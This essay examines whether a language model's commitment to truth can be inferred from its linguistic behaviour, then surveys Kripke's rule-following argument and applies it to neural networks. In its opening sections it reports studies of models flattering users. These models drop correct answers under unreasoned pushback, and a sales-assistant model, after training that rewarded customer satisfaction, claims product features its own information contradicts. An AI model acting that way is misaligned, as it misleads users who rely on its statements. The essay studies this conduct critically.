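# Can a language model's commitments to truth be inferred from how it uses language?

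## What the question asks

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and much of what they write has the form of statements of fact. Suppose a user asks a model whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. The model answers, "Yes, that is true." The user objects that everybody knows it is Sydney, and angrily repeats the objection. A few messages later, the model apologises and writes that Canberra is not the capital.

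The exchange is invented, but researchers regularly see reversals like it and call the tendency sycophancy. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4–11% of their answers when asked only "Are you sure?" and 15–34% when given a false counter-claim. A model in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) apologized without changing its answer. It had said that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, and when the user objected vaguely, it replied that the user was right, that the Wall fell in 1989, and that it was sorry for the error.

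The phrase "commitment to truth" has at least three meanings. Whether this behavior shows that a model has no commitment to truth depends on which meaning is used.

### Three senses of "commitment to truth"

A speaker who tells someone that Canberra is the capital of Australia should normally defend the claim if challenged, accept what follows from it (such as that Sydney is not the capital), and withdraw it if she turns out to be wrong. The American philosopher Robert Brandom built a theory of language on this idea. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) summarises him as holding that to assert something is to take on a social commitment, and that the strength of the commitment should match the speaker's entitlement, meaning the reasons she has for the claim. A listener may then use the claim as a premise, so if the speaker overclaimed, the listener's reasoning will contain the error too.

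The question is mainly whether an observer can infer commitment in this sense from how a model uses language. A changed answer doesn't prove that commitment is missing, since withdrawing a mistaken claim is part of answering for it. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested how eleven commercial models respond to pushback, using arithmetic problems with known answers for some of them. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 tended to redo the calculation. Under four of the six civil forms of pushback, 70–91% of its replies contained written calculation, against 15% when nobody objected, and most of those replies reached the correct answer. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones when the user voiced a contrary opinion, and mostly showed no work. A simple count of reversals would not distinguish these two behaviours. The Canberra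 reversal resembles Haiku's, since the user offered no reason and the first answer was right.

"Commitment to truth" can also mean holding a view about how truth behaves. Many people assume, usually without saying so, that every statement is either true or false, a principle philosophers call bivalence. Some ordinary sentences seem to violate it. If three of five patients improved after taking a drug, "the patients improved" does not seem true, and neither does "the patients didn't improve". Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026), in *Neither True nor False*, gave seven small open models a hundred such scenarios and allowed them to answer "Neither". On average, the models answered "Neither" to both sentences in only 5% of scenarios, and they judged the negative sentence false 84% of the time.

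Another test uses statements about one another's truth. Suppose A states that B is true, B states that C is false, and C states that A is false and B is true. This set has exactly one solution, in which A and B are true and C is false, although it looks like a paradox. In *Phantom Paradoxes*, Bae (2026) found that four open models called solvable circular sets like this one inconsistent more often than matched sets without the circle, by 31 percentage points on average. The effect also appeared when Bae replaced true and false utterances with registers that were on or off, so it may reflect trouble with this kind of reasoning more than an opinion about truth. Still, the word "true" is the natural place to look for a model's views about truth, because accepting or rejecting sentences that contain the word shows how the model takes truth to work, if it has any such view.

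Finally, a person may be committed to truth in the sense of caring about it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished the liar from the bullshitter. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, as *The Polite Liar* (2025) puts it, whereas a bullshitter is indifferent to how things are. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this indifference. They compared the probability *p* that a model gives to a statement in a multiple-choice question with the model's explicit claim *y*, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Their index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y*. A score near 1 means that the claims are barely correlated with the probabilities. An honest speaker scores near 0, and so does a consistent liar, who reliably claims the opposite of the truth.

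The same researchers ran an experiment in a simulated shop, with an older model, Llama-3-8b, as the sales assistant. Before further training, the model claimed that a product had the feature the customer wanted in 11.8% of the cases where its own information contradicted this. After training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction, it did so in 67.9% of them. Liang and colleagues concluded that the model had mainly become uncommitted to reporting the information it had, rather than confused about the products. However, their measure of "internal belief" is itself a probability over the model's answers, so they compared two pieces of the model's behaviour, and whether either counts as a belief is a separate question.

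Caring about truth could be what makes a speaker answer for claims reliably. Someone who cares whether Canberra is the capital has a motive to check before conceding that they were wrong. But a speaker can be answerable for a claim without caring whether it is true. A car dealer who tells a buyer that a car has had one owner, without knowing or caring whether it has, is still answerable for saying so.

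### How a language model produces text

Developers first train a model on a very large amount of human writing. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After enough training, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. It will continue a geography textbook with facts about capitals, and a story about a confused tourist with mistakes about them.

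Further training turns this general text predictor into an assistant by making some kinds of reply more probable than others. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes the assistant the company is aiming for, one that is both helpful and honest. Anthropic writes that the document directly shapes its models' behaviour, but concedes that they might not always live up to it.

When a user sends a message, the model computes probabilities for the next token, draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. The draw is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers. If a model gave "No" a 3% chance after the Canberra question, about three users in a hundred would get that answer without any pressure. Huang and Zhang drew each model's answer to each of their moral questions 21 times before applying any pushback. They note that even 21 identical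 answers are compatible with a chance of up to 13% of getting the other answer.

When the user complains about Canberra, the model generates its next reply from the whole conversation so far, and its earlier answer, "Yes, that is true", has no special standing in that input. The earlier words do influence the reply. Huang and Zhang planted verdicts in the transcript that the models would seldom have given on their own. Without pushback, the models kept these verdicts more often than they would have given them in a fresh sample. This resembles consistency, but it extends to words that someone else wrote for the model.

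Giannakidou and Mari (2024), in *The Human and the Mechanical*, describe language models as proficient at generating statistically probable outputs, and infer that the models cannot form beliefs about the world. Their description of the outputs fits how the models work, but it can mislead if "probable" suggests a forecast of what a human author would have written. After the second round of training, the probabilities also reflect what the developer rewarded, which could be accuracy or flattery.

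### Three bodies of use

"Use" covers what a speaker says, accepts, rejects and infers, or would in situations that have not arisen. For a language model, "use" could refer to three bodies of evidence.

A language model learns from human text, which contains many correct statements about Canberra, some wrong ones about Sydney, and countless examples of people asserting things, arguing over them and retracting them. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) observes that models get their linguistic competence from patterns in such text, and that language technology has thereby given computational form to the slogan, associated with Ludwig Wittgenstein, that meaning is use. If meaning comes from use, human text is a plausible source for the meaning of a model's words. It is a much less plausible source of the model's commitments, because the people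 who wrote it were committing only themselves.

The model's actual outputs are everything it has written in every conversation. This record is enormous but finite, and it may contain both "Canberra is the capital" and "Canberra is not the capital". To decide which statement to hold the model to, we have to look at how each was produced.

That leads to the model's dispositions, meaning how it would respond to any prompt, whether or not anyone sends it. A person's dispositions are hard to examine because she remembers being asked the same question before. Researchers can restart a model from the same text as often as they like, and Huang and Zhang did so about 760,000 times. Researchers can also change one part of the conversation and keep the rest the same. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the stance in a user's message ("I think that's wrong") from any answer the message supplied.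 In the smaller open models that Tran tested, supplying the correct answer fixed at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing. A challenge that supplied no answer unsettled correct answers without steering the model towards any particular replacement. Such models might therefore respond quite differently to "That's wrong" and "It's Sydney", and one transcript of the Canberra exchange would not show the difference.

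A model's dispositions also show whether it uses a claim or only repeats it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) planted falsehoods such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. It then asked for a travel itinerary suited to the climate of Canada's capital, or for an estimate of the capital's height above sea level, without mentioning that the claim was in dispute. A model that relies on the claim will tell the traveller to prepare for altitude, while one that only repeats it when asked will plan a trip to Ottawa. The equivalent question for Canberra would be where a diplomat posted to Australia's capital should look for a flat.

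### Meaning, belief, assertion and commitment

A parrot trained to say "Canberra is the capital" produces a sentence that means something in English, but the parrot means nothing by it. Some philosophers think language models are in the same position. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) begins with ambiguous words. When a speaker says "bat", her intention determines whether she is talking about an animal or sports equipment. If meaning always requires such intentions and models have none, their outputs are meaningless, however well they read. Both premises can be disputed.

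A person who quotes a sentence understands it but does not assert it, which would mean putting it forward as true. Someone who says, "My brother says that Sydney is the capital," is responsible for reporting her brother correctly, while he is responsible for the claim about Sydney. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models register this difference, using a kind of sentence that the philosopher G. E. Moore made famous, such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence could be true, but asserting it is absurd because asserting that it is raining represents the speaker as believing it. The absurdity disappears if she is only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and then adding her own comment. Twelve models largely followed this pattern. They accepted such sentences more often when the first half was read aloud, by 53 percentage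 points when they reasoned before answering and by 40 when they did not. The result shows that models can classify other people's assertions, but it leaves open whether they make any themselves. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the models were recalling what philosophers have written about Moore's paradox.

To believe something is to take it to be so, and a speaker can believe what she says without asserting it. For example, an actor playing a geography teacher may say on stage that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and may understand and believe the line, but she isn't asserting it. If she had said Sydney because the script called for it, the audience could not fairly complain. This poses a problem for studying chat assistants, because a user can ask one to play a part, and its ordinary helpful manner is also a product of training.

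A liar commits to a claim without believing it. A guide who tells tourists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, knowing it isn't, is as answerable for the claim as an honest guide would be. Commitment is therefore easier to check than belief. Computer scientists ran into the problem of checking belief when they designed a standard language for messages between software agents. According to *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026), the standard allowed an agent to inform another of something only if it believed it, but nobody outside the agent could verify that belief, so some researchers rewrote the rules in terms of public commitments.

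Researchers disagree about how much assertion requires. Linguists commonly define it as publicly committing oneself to the truth of a proposition, and *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) adopts this definition. Giannakidou and Mari also require the speaker to judge, from evidence about the world, that the content is true, and they deny that models can do this. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers a more relaxed view, on which a model's statements might be "quasi-assertions" that lack belief and intention but pass on knowledge in much the same way as assertions. It gives the example of an airport loudspeaker, suggesting that if an announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it, the same announcement may be one when a computer makes it. Travellers will go to the announced gate in either case, but if the gate is wrong, they will complain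 to the airline. The example is therefore better evidence that somebody is answerable for the announcement than that the computer is.

### Two inferences

Someone might try to draw two conclusions about the Canberra exchange from facts about how the model uses language. The first, about meaning, is that the model means what English speakers mean by "capital" and "true". The second, about commitment, is that by answering "Yes, that is true", the model, or whoever counts as the speaker, became answerable for the claim that Canberra is the capital.

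Knowing what a model means by its words would not establish that it is committed to their truth. An actor's lines have a definite meaning, but she is not vouching for them when she speaks them. Even if an observer established beyond doubt that a model uses "true" to mean true, everything it writes could still be closer to recitation or performance.

Showing that a model has commitments would also not settle what, if anything, it means by its words. A tourist who signs a rental agreement in Portuguese without being able to read it still owes the deposit it specifies. The public meaning of the words determines what she owes, and her own use of Portuguese contributes nothing because she doesn't use the language. People might similarly hold a model to its statements even if its own use of language left open what, if anything, it meant. The best-known reason to think that past use does leave this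 open is Saul Kripke's example of "quus", an invented operation that matches addition on every sum done so far but differs on others.

Both inferences also have to get from what a speaker does to what it ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) points out that dispositions concern what we would say and, on the face of it, not what we ought to say. A model might reliably answer "Canberra" when first asked for Australia's capital and "Sydney" after the user's third complaint. Both answers fit its dispositions. To call the second one a lapse, an observer needs a standard that the model can fall short of, and has to find that standard in the same record of use that contains the lapse.

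## Kripke's argument that past use does not settle meaning

An answer can be a mistake only by some standard, and the obvious standard for someone's use of a word is what she means by it. If a woman means addition by "+", then "125" is the right answer to "68 + 57" and "5" is a mistake. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke asked what makes it true that she means addition. He argued that her past use of the sign does not make this true, and that it is hard to find anything else about her that does.

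The book is a reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), in which Wittgenstein remarks that a rule could not settle what to do, because any action can be made out to accord with it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*, Kripke said he was presenting Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, and thought Wittgenstein would probably not approve of many of his formulations. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, notes that Kripke did not endorse the book's views himself, which is why philosophers often attribute them to "Kripkenstein". She considers the issues as unresolved now as when he raised them.

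### Plus and quus

Suppose Jones has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. That limit is unrealistically low, but everyone has some limit, because a person adds only finitely many numbers. Someone asks her for 68 + 57. She works it out and says "125".

A sceptic tells her that she should have said "5". He agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. His suggestion is that when Jones used "+" in the past, she meant a different operation, which Kripke called quaddition, or "quus" for short:

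x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

The numbers 12 and 10 are both below 57, so plus and quus both give 22. The two functions also agree on every other sum Jones has done. Neither 68 nor 57 is below 57, so for these numbers plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. If Jones meant quus all along and wants to keep using the sign in the same way, she should answer "5".

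"125" is therefore the right answer only if it is the sum of the two numbers and Jones uses "+" to mean addition. The sceptic accepts the arithmetic and doubts only that Jones means addition.

Words outside arithmetic also have rival interpretations that fit past use. Kripke invented the word "tabair", which applies to chairs at the foot of the Eiffel Tower and to tables everywhere else. If Jones has never been to Paris, everything she has called a table was also a tabair.

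### Whether there is anything to know

Jones will probably protest that she knows what she meant. The sceptic grants that she remembers every sum she ever did and everything that went through her mind at the time, and he asks which of these facts makes it true that she meant plus.

This is a stronger question than how she knows. A historian may never find out what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday, but presumably he ate something. The blood type of Sherlock Holmes is another matter. No evidence about it has gone missing, because Conan Doyle never gave him one. On the sceptic's view, what Jones meant by "+" is like Holmes's blood type. The argument goes as follows:

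1. If Jones meant plus and not quus, some fact about her made it so.
2. That fact must pick out plus from every rival that fits her past use, and it must show why "125" is the answer she should give.
3. No fact about her behaviour, her mind or her dispositions does this.
4. So there is no fact that Jones meant plus.
5. The same reasoning applies to every other word and speaker, and to the present as well as the past, so nobody means anything by any word.

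Kripke's sceptic begins by questioning what words meant in the past, because he needs words that mean something now to state his challenge. Kripke called the conclusion that no words have meaning "insane and intolerable". It is also self-defeating, since if it were true, the sentence stating it would mean nothing.

Not everyone separates the two questions completely. Verheggen reports that Hannah Ginsborg thinks the argument depends on Jones's inability to know that "125" fits her earlier use, while Alexander Miller disagrees and defends the usual reading, on which the sceptic's interrogation is only a dramatic device.

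Kripke spent most of the argument on the third step, for which he considered about ten candidate facts. Jones might say that she learned a procedure. To add x and y, she counts out a heap of x marbles and a heap of y marbles, pushes them together, and counts the result. But she has also counted only finitely many heaps. Perhaps by "count" she meant "quount", which agrees with counting except for heaps made by joining two heaps when one of them has 57 marbles or more. The quount of such a heap is always 5. If she gives a further rule to explain what she meant by "count", the sceptic can reinterpret that rule too. A mental picture would not settle what she meant either, because she could apply the same picture in different ways. A special feeling that accompanied every "+" would, like a headache, give her no reason to prefer "125" to "5".

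### The reply from dispositions

Nobody had asked Jones for 68 + 57 before, but it was already true that she would say "125" if someone did, just as a glass sitting safely in a cupboard is still fragile. On the simplest dispositional theory, to mean plus is to be disposed to answer "x + y" with the sum, and to mean quus is to be disposed to answer with the result of quus. The theory rules out Jones having meant quus as Kripke first defined it, since she would then be disposed to say "5". It also fits the slogan that meaning is use, if use includes dispositions. Kripke made three objections to the theory.

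Dispositions, like past use, are finite. Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to answer with their sum. The sceptic can therefore redefine quus so that it agrees with plus for all the numbers Jones could ever handle and gives 5 for the rest, in which case her dispositions fit both functions.

Kripke argued that we cannot show Jones means addition by claiming that she would give the sum if she lived long enough and had a large enough brain, because nobody knows what she would do in that condition. She might go insane, or start to follow a quus-like rule. We could stipulate that the enlarged Jones carries out whatever she now intends by "+", but then she will give the sum only if she now intends addition, which is the point in dispute.

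People also have dispositions to make mistakes. Suppose Smith regularly forgets to carry, and answers "28" when asked for 19 + 19. We would say that he means plus and got the sum wrong. But if his dispositions determine what he means, then he means an operation like addition without the carrying, and "28" is correct. A defender of the theory can set Smith's bad dispositions aside, but has to identify them without assuming that he means plus.

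Kripke's remaining objection is that what a speaker will say does not determine what she should say. He writes, "The relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive." This objection would apply even if Jones lived forever and never made a mistake.

How much this objection adds depends on how strong the "should" is. Some philosophers hold that meaning something by a word puts the speaker under an obligation, whatever she wants. Others, including Anandi Hattiangadi, think that meaning only sorts uses into correct and incorrect ones, and that Jones ought to give the correct answer only if he has some further aim, such as telling the truth. The weaker view seems more plausible. A man who lies about the colour of his car misapplies the word "red", and he may be doing something wrong, but he isn't violating an obligation created by the word's meaning. His lie works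 only if "red" keeps its meaning. On this view, the dispositionalist can meet the objection by explaining what makes an answer correct, which the problem of mistakes already required.

### Idealised and composite dispositions

Simon Blackburn replied to the problem of finitude that a glass is also finite, yet there is no end to the locations where it would break, including Alpha Centauri, which it will never reach. Perhaps Jones's dispositions likewise extend to numbers she will never reach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could break on Alpha Centauri without first changing, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to handle such numbers. With that brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks this means she has the potential to become world champion.

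Jared Warren proposed a version in 2020 that doesn't need the enormous brain. Guardo (2021) explains it step by step in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*. When Jones adds two long numbers on paper, she works from right to left, one column at a time. In each column she adds two digits and anything carried over, writes down the last digit of the result, and carries the rest. She couldn't complete a sum with a trillion columns, but she is disposed to add any one of those columns correctly. Warren says that she therefore has a "composite" disposition to give the sum, because these linked dispositions would produce it. Guardo thinks this is a promising answer to the problem of finitude.

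Warren accounts for mistakes by counting only some of a speaker's dispositions. Conditions have to be normal, with nothing such as drink or exhaustion interfering with her thinking. She has to give the same answer in the overwhelming majority of such situations, and the answer has to be stable, meaning that if she kept checking it, the proportion of different answers would tend towards zero. Jones means plus if she is disposed to give the sum in this way, so an occasional slip late at night doesn't change what she means.

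The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a speaker could pass all these tests while meaning some quus-like function and regularly miscalculating it. Warren can reply that there is no such speaker, because on his theory meaning plus consists in passing the tests. He then needs a reason to accept the theory, and Guardo argues that dispositionalists do not have one. Jones is disposed to say "125" when she is sober and may be disposed to say something else when she is drunk, and she has both dispositions at the same time. Dispositionalists have to explain why only the sober ones fix what she means. They can't answer that the sober ones give the right answers, because which answers are right depends on what she means.

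Guardo also considers the suggestion that certain dispositions count because speakers would have them under ideal conditions. If those conditions include a bigger brain, the dispositions belong to a brain that Jones does not have. If they include only a long life and unlimited paper, some speakers will still make mistakes that cannot be corrected. A theorist who adjusts the conditions until the answers are sums has used addition to choose the conditions. For comparison, Guardo describes how neuroscientists justify the claim that the brain stores general knowledge in the neocortex by citing patients with brain lesions and sketching how the mechanism might work. The comparison shows that the dispositional theory lacks an explanation it ought to have, although someone might still supply one.

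Berg (2025), in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, attacks Warren's conditions. Suppose Jones works out 68 + 57 repeatedly and numbers her attempts. An operation that Berg calls "temporal quaddition" requires the quus answer on prime-numbered attempts (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on) and the sum on all others. Jones says "125" every time, so she departs from temporal quaddition only on the prime-numbered attempts. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and the proportion of departures tends towards zero. Her answers are therefore stable for temporal quaddition as well as for addition.

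Warren could reply that addition fits her answers better because it fits all of them, but using the best fit to determine what a speaker means would make mistakes impossible. Real speakers occasionally slip, and a speaker who slipped on her ninth attempt would then mean an operation that required the slip.

Berg's other cases do not depend on the details of Warren's conditions. One, adapted from Hilary Putnam, concerns a man who cannot tell elms from beeches and consistently calls them all "elms", even when sober. His dispositions suggest that he means "elm or beech" by "elm". Yet he may know that elms and beeches are different trees and that "elm" names only one of them. He would presumably defer to a botanist, and a dispositionalist could count that deference among his dispositions. Berg answers that the standard of correctness would then come from outside the speaker, and that the dispositionalist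 would still have to explain how the community came to have such a standard.

### The community's use and natural meanings

Paul Horwich accepts that the standard comes from outside the speaker. In his community-use theory, a person means by a word whatever it means in her linguistic community, so Smith's "28" is a mistake because the people around him carry when they add. In *Meaning* (1998), Horwich identifies the meaning of a word with the basic regularity that explains how people use it overall. For "+", this might be a tendency to accept the results of a standard procedure. Tiredness and inattention also influence what people say, but they are not part of the regularity, so they do not affect the meaning.

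Horwich also answers the objection about what a speaker should say. A plain fact can have consequences for what people ought to do when combined with a general principle. For example, if people should believe what is true, and 68 + 57 is 125, then they should believe that 68 + 57 is 125. Facts about dispositions could have such consequences in the same way, without being normative themselves.

Horwich's theory assumes that one regularity is the basic one, and that an investigator could identify it without already knowing what the word means. The community faces much the same difficulty as Jones. Blackburn pointed out that a community's dispositions are finite too, so they fit both plus and a version of quus that differs from it only for numbers beyond anyone's reach. Wright (1984) likewise concluded that the community fares no better than the isolated speaker when meaning is treated as an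 objective standard. A whole community can also be wrong. In Boghossian's example, cows look so much like horses on a dark night that everyone would call them horses. Horwich can attribute this error to the darkness rather than to the basic regularity. But that reply doesn't help him choose between plus and a version of quus that nobody will ever have occasion to distinguish from it. He would have to say that plus gives the simpler explanation.

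David Lewis held that a preference of this kind is part of what determines meaning. In a 1983 paper on properties, he argued that some groupings are more natural than others because their members really are alike. Green things resemble each other more than things that are "grue", meaning green until some future date and blue afterwards. Similarly, someone who adds does the same thing whatever the size of the numbers, while someone who quadds does one thing with small numbers and something else with large ones. Lewis called quadding "worse by a disjunction". On his view, what Jones means is the most natural of the meanings that fit her use.

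Kripke objected that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses only if there is already some fact for them to be about. This objection does not apply to Lewis, who holds that naturalness helps to make it a fact that Jones meant plus. But Lewis has to assume that naturalness is an objective feature of the world and that it belongs to mathematical functions as well as to physical properties. Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness covers both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Jones knows what she means without working it out from a theory of natural properties. This seems less serious, since a person can know she is in pain without knowing what being in pain consists in. Carla Merino-Rajme's objection is harder to answer. She argues that even if naturalness determines that Jones meant plus, it does not explain why Jones should say "125".

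Two more recent proposals avoid some of Lewis's metaphysics. Verheggen summarises one by James Shaw, which uses only our everyday idea of regularity. On this account, Jones meant addition because addition is the most regular way to continue from the core of good applications that she and others have made. Shaw leaves aside what she should say, and he would also have to explain what makes an application "good" without relying on its meaning. Henry Jackman, who makes the other proposal, thinks Kripke was wrong to tie each word to its own small set of dispositions. If an interpreter assigns meanings and beliefs together to make sense of everything a speaker does, the best interpretation can treat some of her answers as mistakes.

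### Meaning as partly or wholly basic

Hannah Ginsborg holds that to mean something by a word is to be disposed to use it in certain ways and also to take those uses to be appropriate. A child who has learned to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says "10" and takes "10" to be the appropriate thing to say after what came before. On Ginsborg's view, the child can do this without having in mind a rule that makes it appropriate. Ginsborg calls this "primitive normativity" because she does not explain it in terms of anything else.

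She must assume that a person can find a response appropriate before she understands what would make it so. Children seem to do this, but it is doubtful that adding a sense of appropriateness helps against the sceptic. Smith presumably finds "28" just as appropriate as Jones finds "38", so his errors may again count as correct. Miller and others also argue that a pattern of appropriate responses, like a pattern of actual ones, fits more than one meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Brandom's theory faces the same complaint. He explains a sentence's meaning by what a speaker commits herself to in uttering it and what would entitle her to utter it. If we describe these commitments and entitlements without saying what any sentence means, several assignments of meaning may fit them equally well.

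Some philosophers conclude that we should stop trying to explain meaning in terms of something else. Perhaps it is simply a basic fact about Jones that she meant plus. Kripke conceded that this view might in a sense be irrefutable, but he called it "desperate". It is mysterious how a state of Jones's finite mind could determine the right answer to endlessly many sums, and how she could be directly aware of that state.

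Colin McGinn replied that lacking a theory of something is not a good reason to doubt that it exists. Ordinary intentions also apply to cases that nobody has considered, which is the feature of meaning that puzzled Kripke. In an example from Wright, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a landowner intends to prosecute anyone who trespasses on her land. Her intention covers any number of people and occasions, though she has not thought of them one by one. Lawson (2025) argues similarly in *Kripkenstein's Monster* that Jones needs only a process that she can extend to new cases, not an infinite table of answers in her head. These replies make the idea of a basic state of meaning less strange. They won't persuade the sceptic, who would ask which process it is and what the landowner means by "trespass". But his usual question, what the fact of meaning something consists in, is no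 objection to someone who holds that this fact is basic and doesn't consist in anything else.

Hattiangadi accepts an unwelcome consequence of this view. She argues that there could be a world physically identical to ours in which people mean quus by "+". Anyone who takes meaning as basic but rejects this possibility must hold that the physical facts settle what people mean, even though we cannot explain how.

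Boghossian, who is sympathetic to treating the content of thoughts as basic, raised a further difficulty about how Jones's grasp of a rule guides her. If she has to infer from the rule what to do in a new case, she must follow a rule of inference, and then she needs another inference to apply that rule. Miller answers that a properly trained person applies the rule directly, without inference.

### The sceptical solution

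Kripke's own proposal, which he offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, is a "sceptical solution" that he compared with David Hume's treatment of causation. On this view, the sceptic is right that no fact settles what a speaker means, but ordinary talk about meaning never depended on such a fact.

Kripke asked when people may properly say "Jones means plus" and what use there is in saying it, rather than what would make the sentence true. A teacher may say it once Jones's answers agree with other people's in enough cases, especially the easy ones, and her mistakes look like failed attempts at the usual procedure. If she answers "115" to 68 + 57, she has probably forgotten to carry, and the teacher corrects her. If she often gives answers like "5", and correction has no effect, the teacher will stop saying that she means plus. Anybody can check these conditions without looking into Jones's mind.

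The practice is useful because people act on one another's words. Kripke's example is a customer who hands a grocer a slip marked "five red apples". The grocer counts aloud to five, handing over an apple at each number. If the grocer used "five" in a quus-like way for apples, the customer could not rely on getting five of them.

Kripke held that people happen to agree in how they go on using words, and that attributing meanings would have no point without this agreement. He did not offer the agreement as a replacement for the missing fact, or claim that "125" is correct because most people would say it, which would be a dispositional theory for groups.

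One consequence is that we can make no sense of a person following a rule if we consider her in isolation. Suppose someone has lived alone on an island since birth. If she feels sure that a new object is "green", nobody is there to disagree, and whatever seems right to her is right. In a community, other people could tell her that she is wrong. Kripke still allows us to say that the islander follows rules if we apply our own tests to her, as though she were one of us.

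### Objections to the problem and the solution

Appealing to a community may only move the problem from the individual to the group. Blackburn argued that if whatever seems right to the islander is right, by the same reasoning whatever seems right to the community is right. He also thought she could check her present use against signs she had made earlier. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker similarly held that a practice requires regularity over many occasions, and that one person can provide it.

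Boghossian argued that the conditions for attributing meaning need not mention other people, since we could state them for one person taken alone. He and others have also questioned whether the sceptical solution is coherent. Even if we say "Jones means plus" not to state a fact but, for example, to let people know that they can rely on her sums, the sentence still has correct and incorrect uses. Perhaps the rule is that we may say it when her answers agree with ours. But something would have to make this our rule, rather than one that lets us say it if her answers agree with ours before the year 2100 or disagree with ours after that. The solution accepts the sceptic's argument that there are no facts about which rule people follow. It must then also accept that there is no fact about which rule governs talk of meaning, even though it relies on there being one.

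George Wilson reads Kripke's conclusion more narrowly, as refuting only the idea that a speaker must first single out a property and then adopt it as the standard for her word. On this reading, there could still be facts about meaning of a more ordinary kind. Critics reply that Wilson has to say what those facts are, and that the sceptic can then challenge those facts in the same way.

Scott Soames thinks that the argument fails earlier, at its third step. In a 1997 paper, he distinguished two senses in which facts about Jones's use might "determine" what she means. The facts might guarantee that she means plus, so that nobody could be like her in all those respects and mean something else. Or we might be able to work out from the facts, by reasoning alone, that she means plus. The quus examples suggest that we cannot work it out by reasoning alone, but they do not rule out a guarantee. Similarly,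 the presence of H2O guarantees the presence of water, yet chemists had to discover this by experiment.

If Soames is right, Jones's use may settle what she means even though no philosopher can show how, and no sceptical solution is needed. Guardo, however, reads Kripke's sceptic as doubting that the notion of meaning makes sense at all. On this reading, only an analysis of the concept would answer the sceptic, so a guarantee that use settles meaning would not be enough.

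John McDowell objects that the argument assumes understanding a sign always involves interpreting it. The sceptic treats whatever Jones offers to show what she meant as another sign that needs interpreting, which leads to a regress if that assumption is true. But just after stating his paradox, Wittgenstein wrote that it rests on a misunderstanding and that there is a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, a point McDowell accuses Kripke of missing. For example, a hiker who has learned to use signposts goes the way they point without first choosing between that reading and the opposite one. Her training has made her a participant in a custom in which going the other way is a mistake.

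This is a convincing account of what it is like to follow a rule, and it means that Jones doesn't need to consult an inner instruction before she says "125". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a narrower question remains, which is what makes standards of correct use possible. For arithmetic, the question is why the custom Jones learned was adding and not quadding. McDowell thinks the question seems urgent only to someone who still holds the mistaken picture. Other philosophers who take meaning as basic, including Verheggen, consider it a fair question and try to answer it without reducing meaning to anything simpler.

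## The same argument when the speaker is a neural network

Kripke's sceptic let Jones remember everything she had ever done with "+", and argued that this still did not settle what she meant by it. Researchers can get nearly as much information about a language model. Its dispositions depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights can compute the probability of each reply to a prompt, without asking the same question many times.

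We can usually find out what a model would say, whereas we can only guess what Jones would say after three glasses of wine. But Kripke's objections apply even if we know all of Jones's dispositions. He argued that they are finite, that they include dispositions to make mistakes, and that they do not determine what she should say. If a model gives "125" a probability of 97% and "115" a probability of 2%, we know exactly how it is disposed to answer, but the probabilities don't show that "115" is a mistake.

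### Sums beyond the model's reach

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. If two numbers are too long to fit, the weights give no probabilities for their sum. A version of quus that agrees with plus on every sum that fits, and gives 5 for the rest, therefore matches the model's dispositions as well as plus does. Developers could build a model that accepts longer texts, but its answers would not show what the original model was disposed to say.

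Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, use Kripke's argument to criticise how researchers test models. They compare a model's training text to the sums Jones has already done. In their view, a model can succeed on new examples that resemble its training text, or on any finite set of examples that don't, without having learned the rule that governs further cases.

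One reply is that training gives a model general dispositions, which apply to new inputs as well as old ones. Barman and colleagues answer that the sceptic will ask what makes these dispositions plus-like, and why anyone should expect longer sums to resemble shorter ones. Another reply comes from learning theory. A learner that assumes every number in a sequence is positive, and changes its mind if a negative one turns up, reaches the truth after at most one revision. But this assumes that "positive" keeps the same meaning as the sequence grows, which the sceptic disputes.

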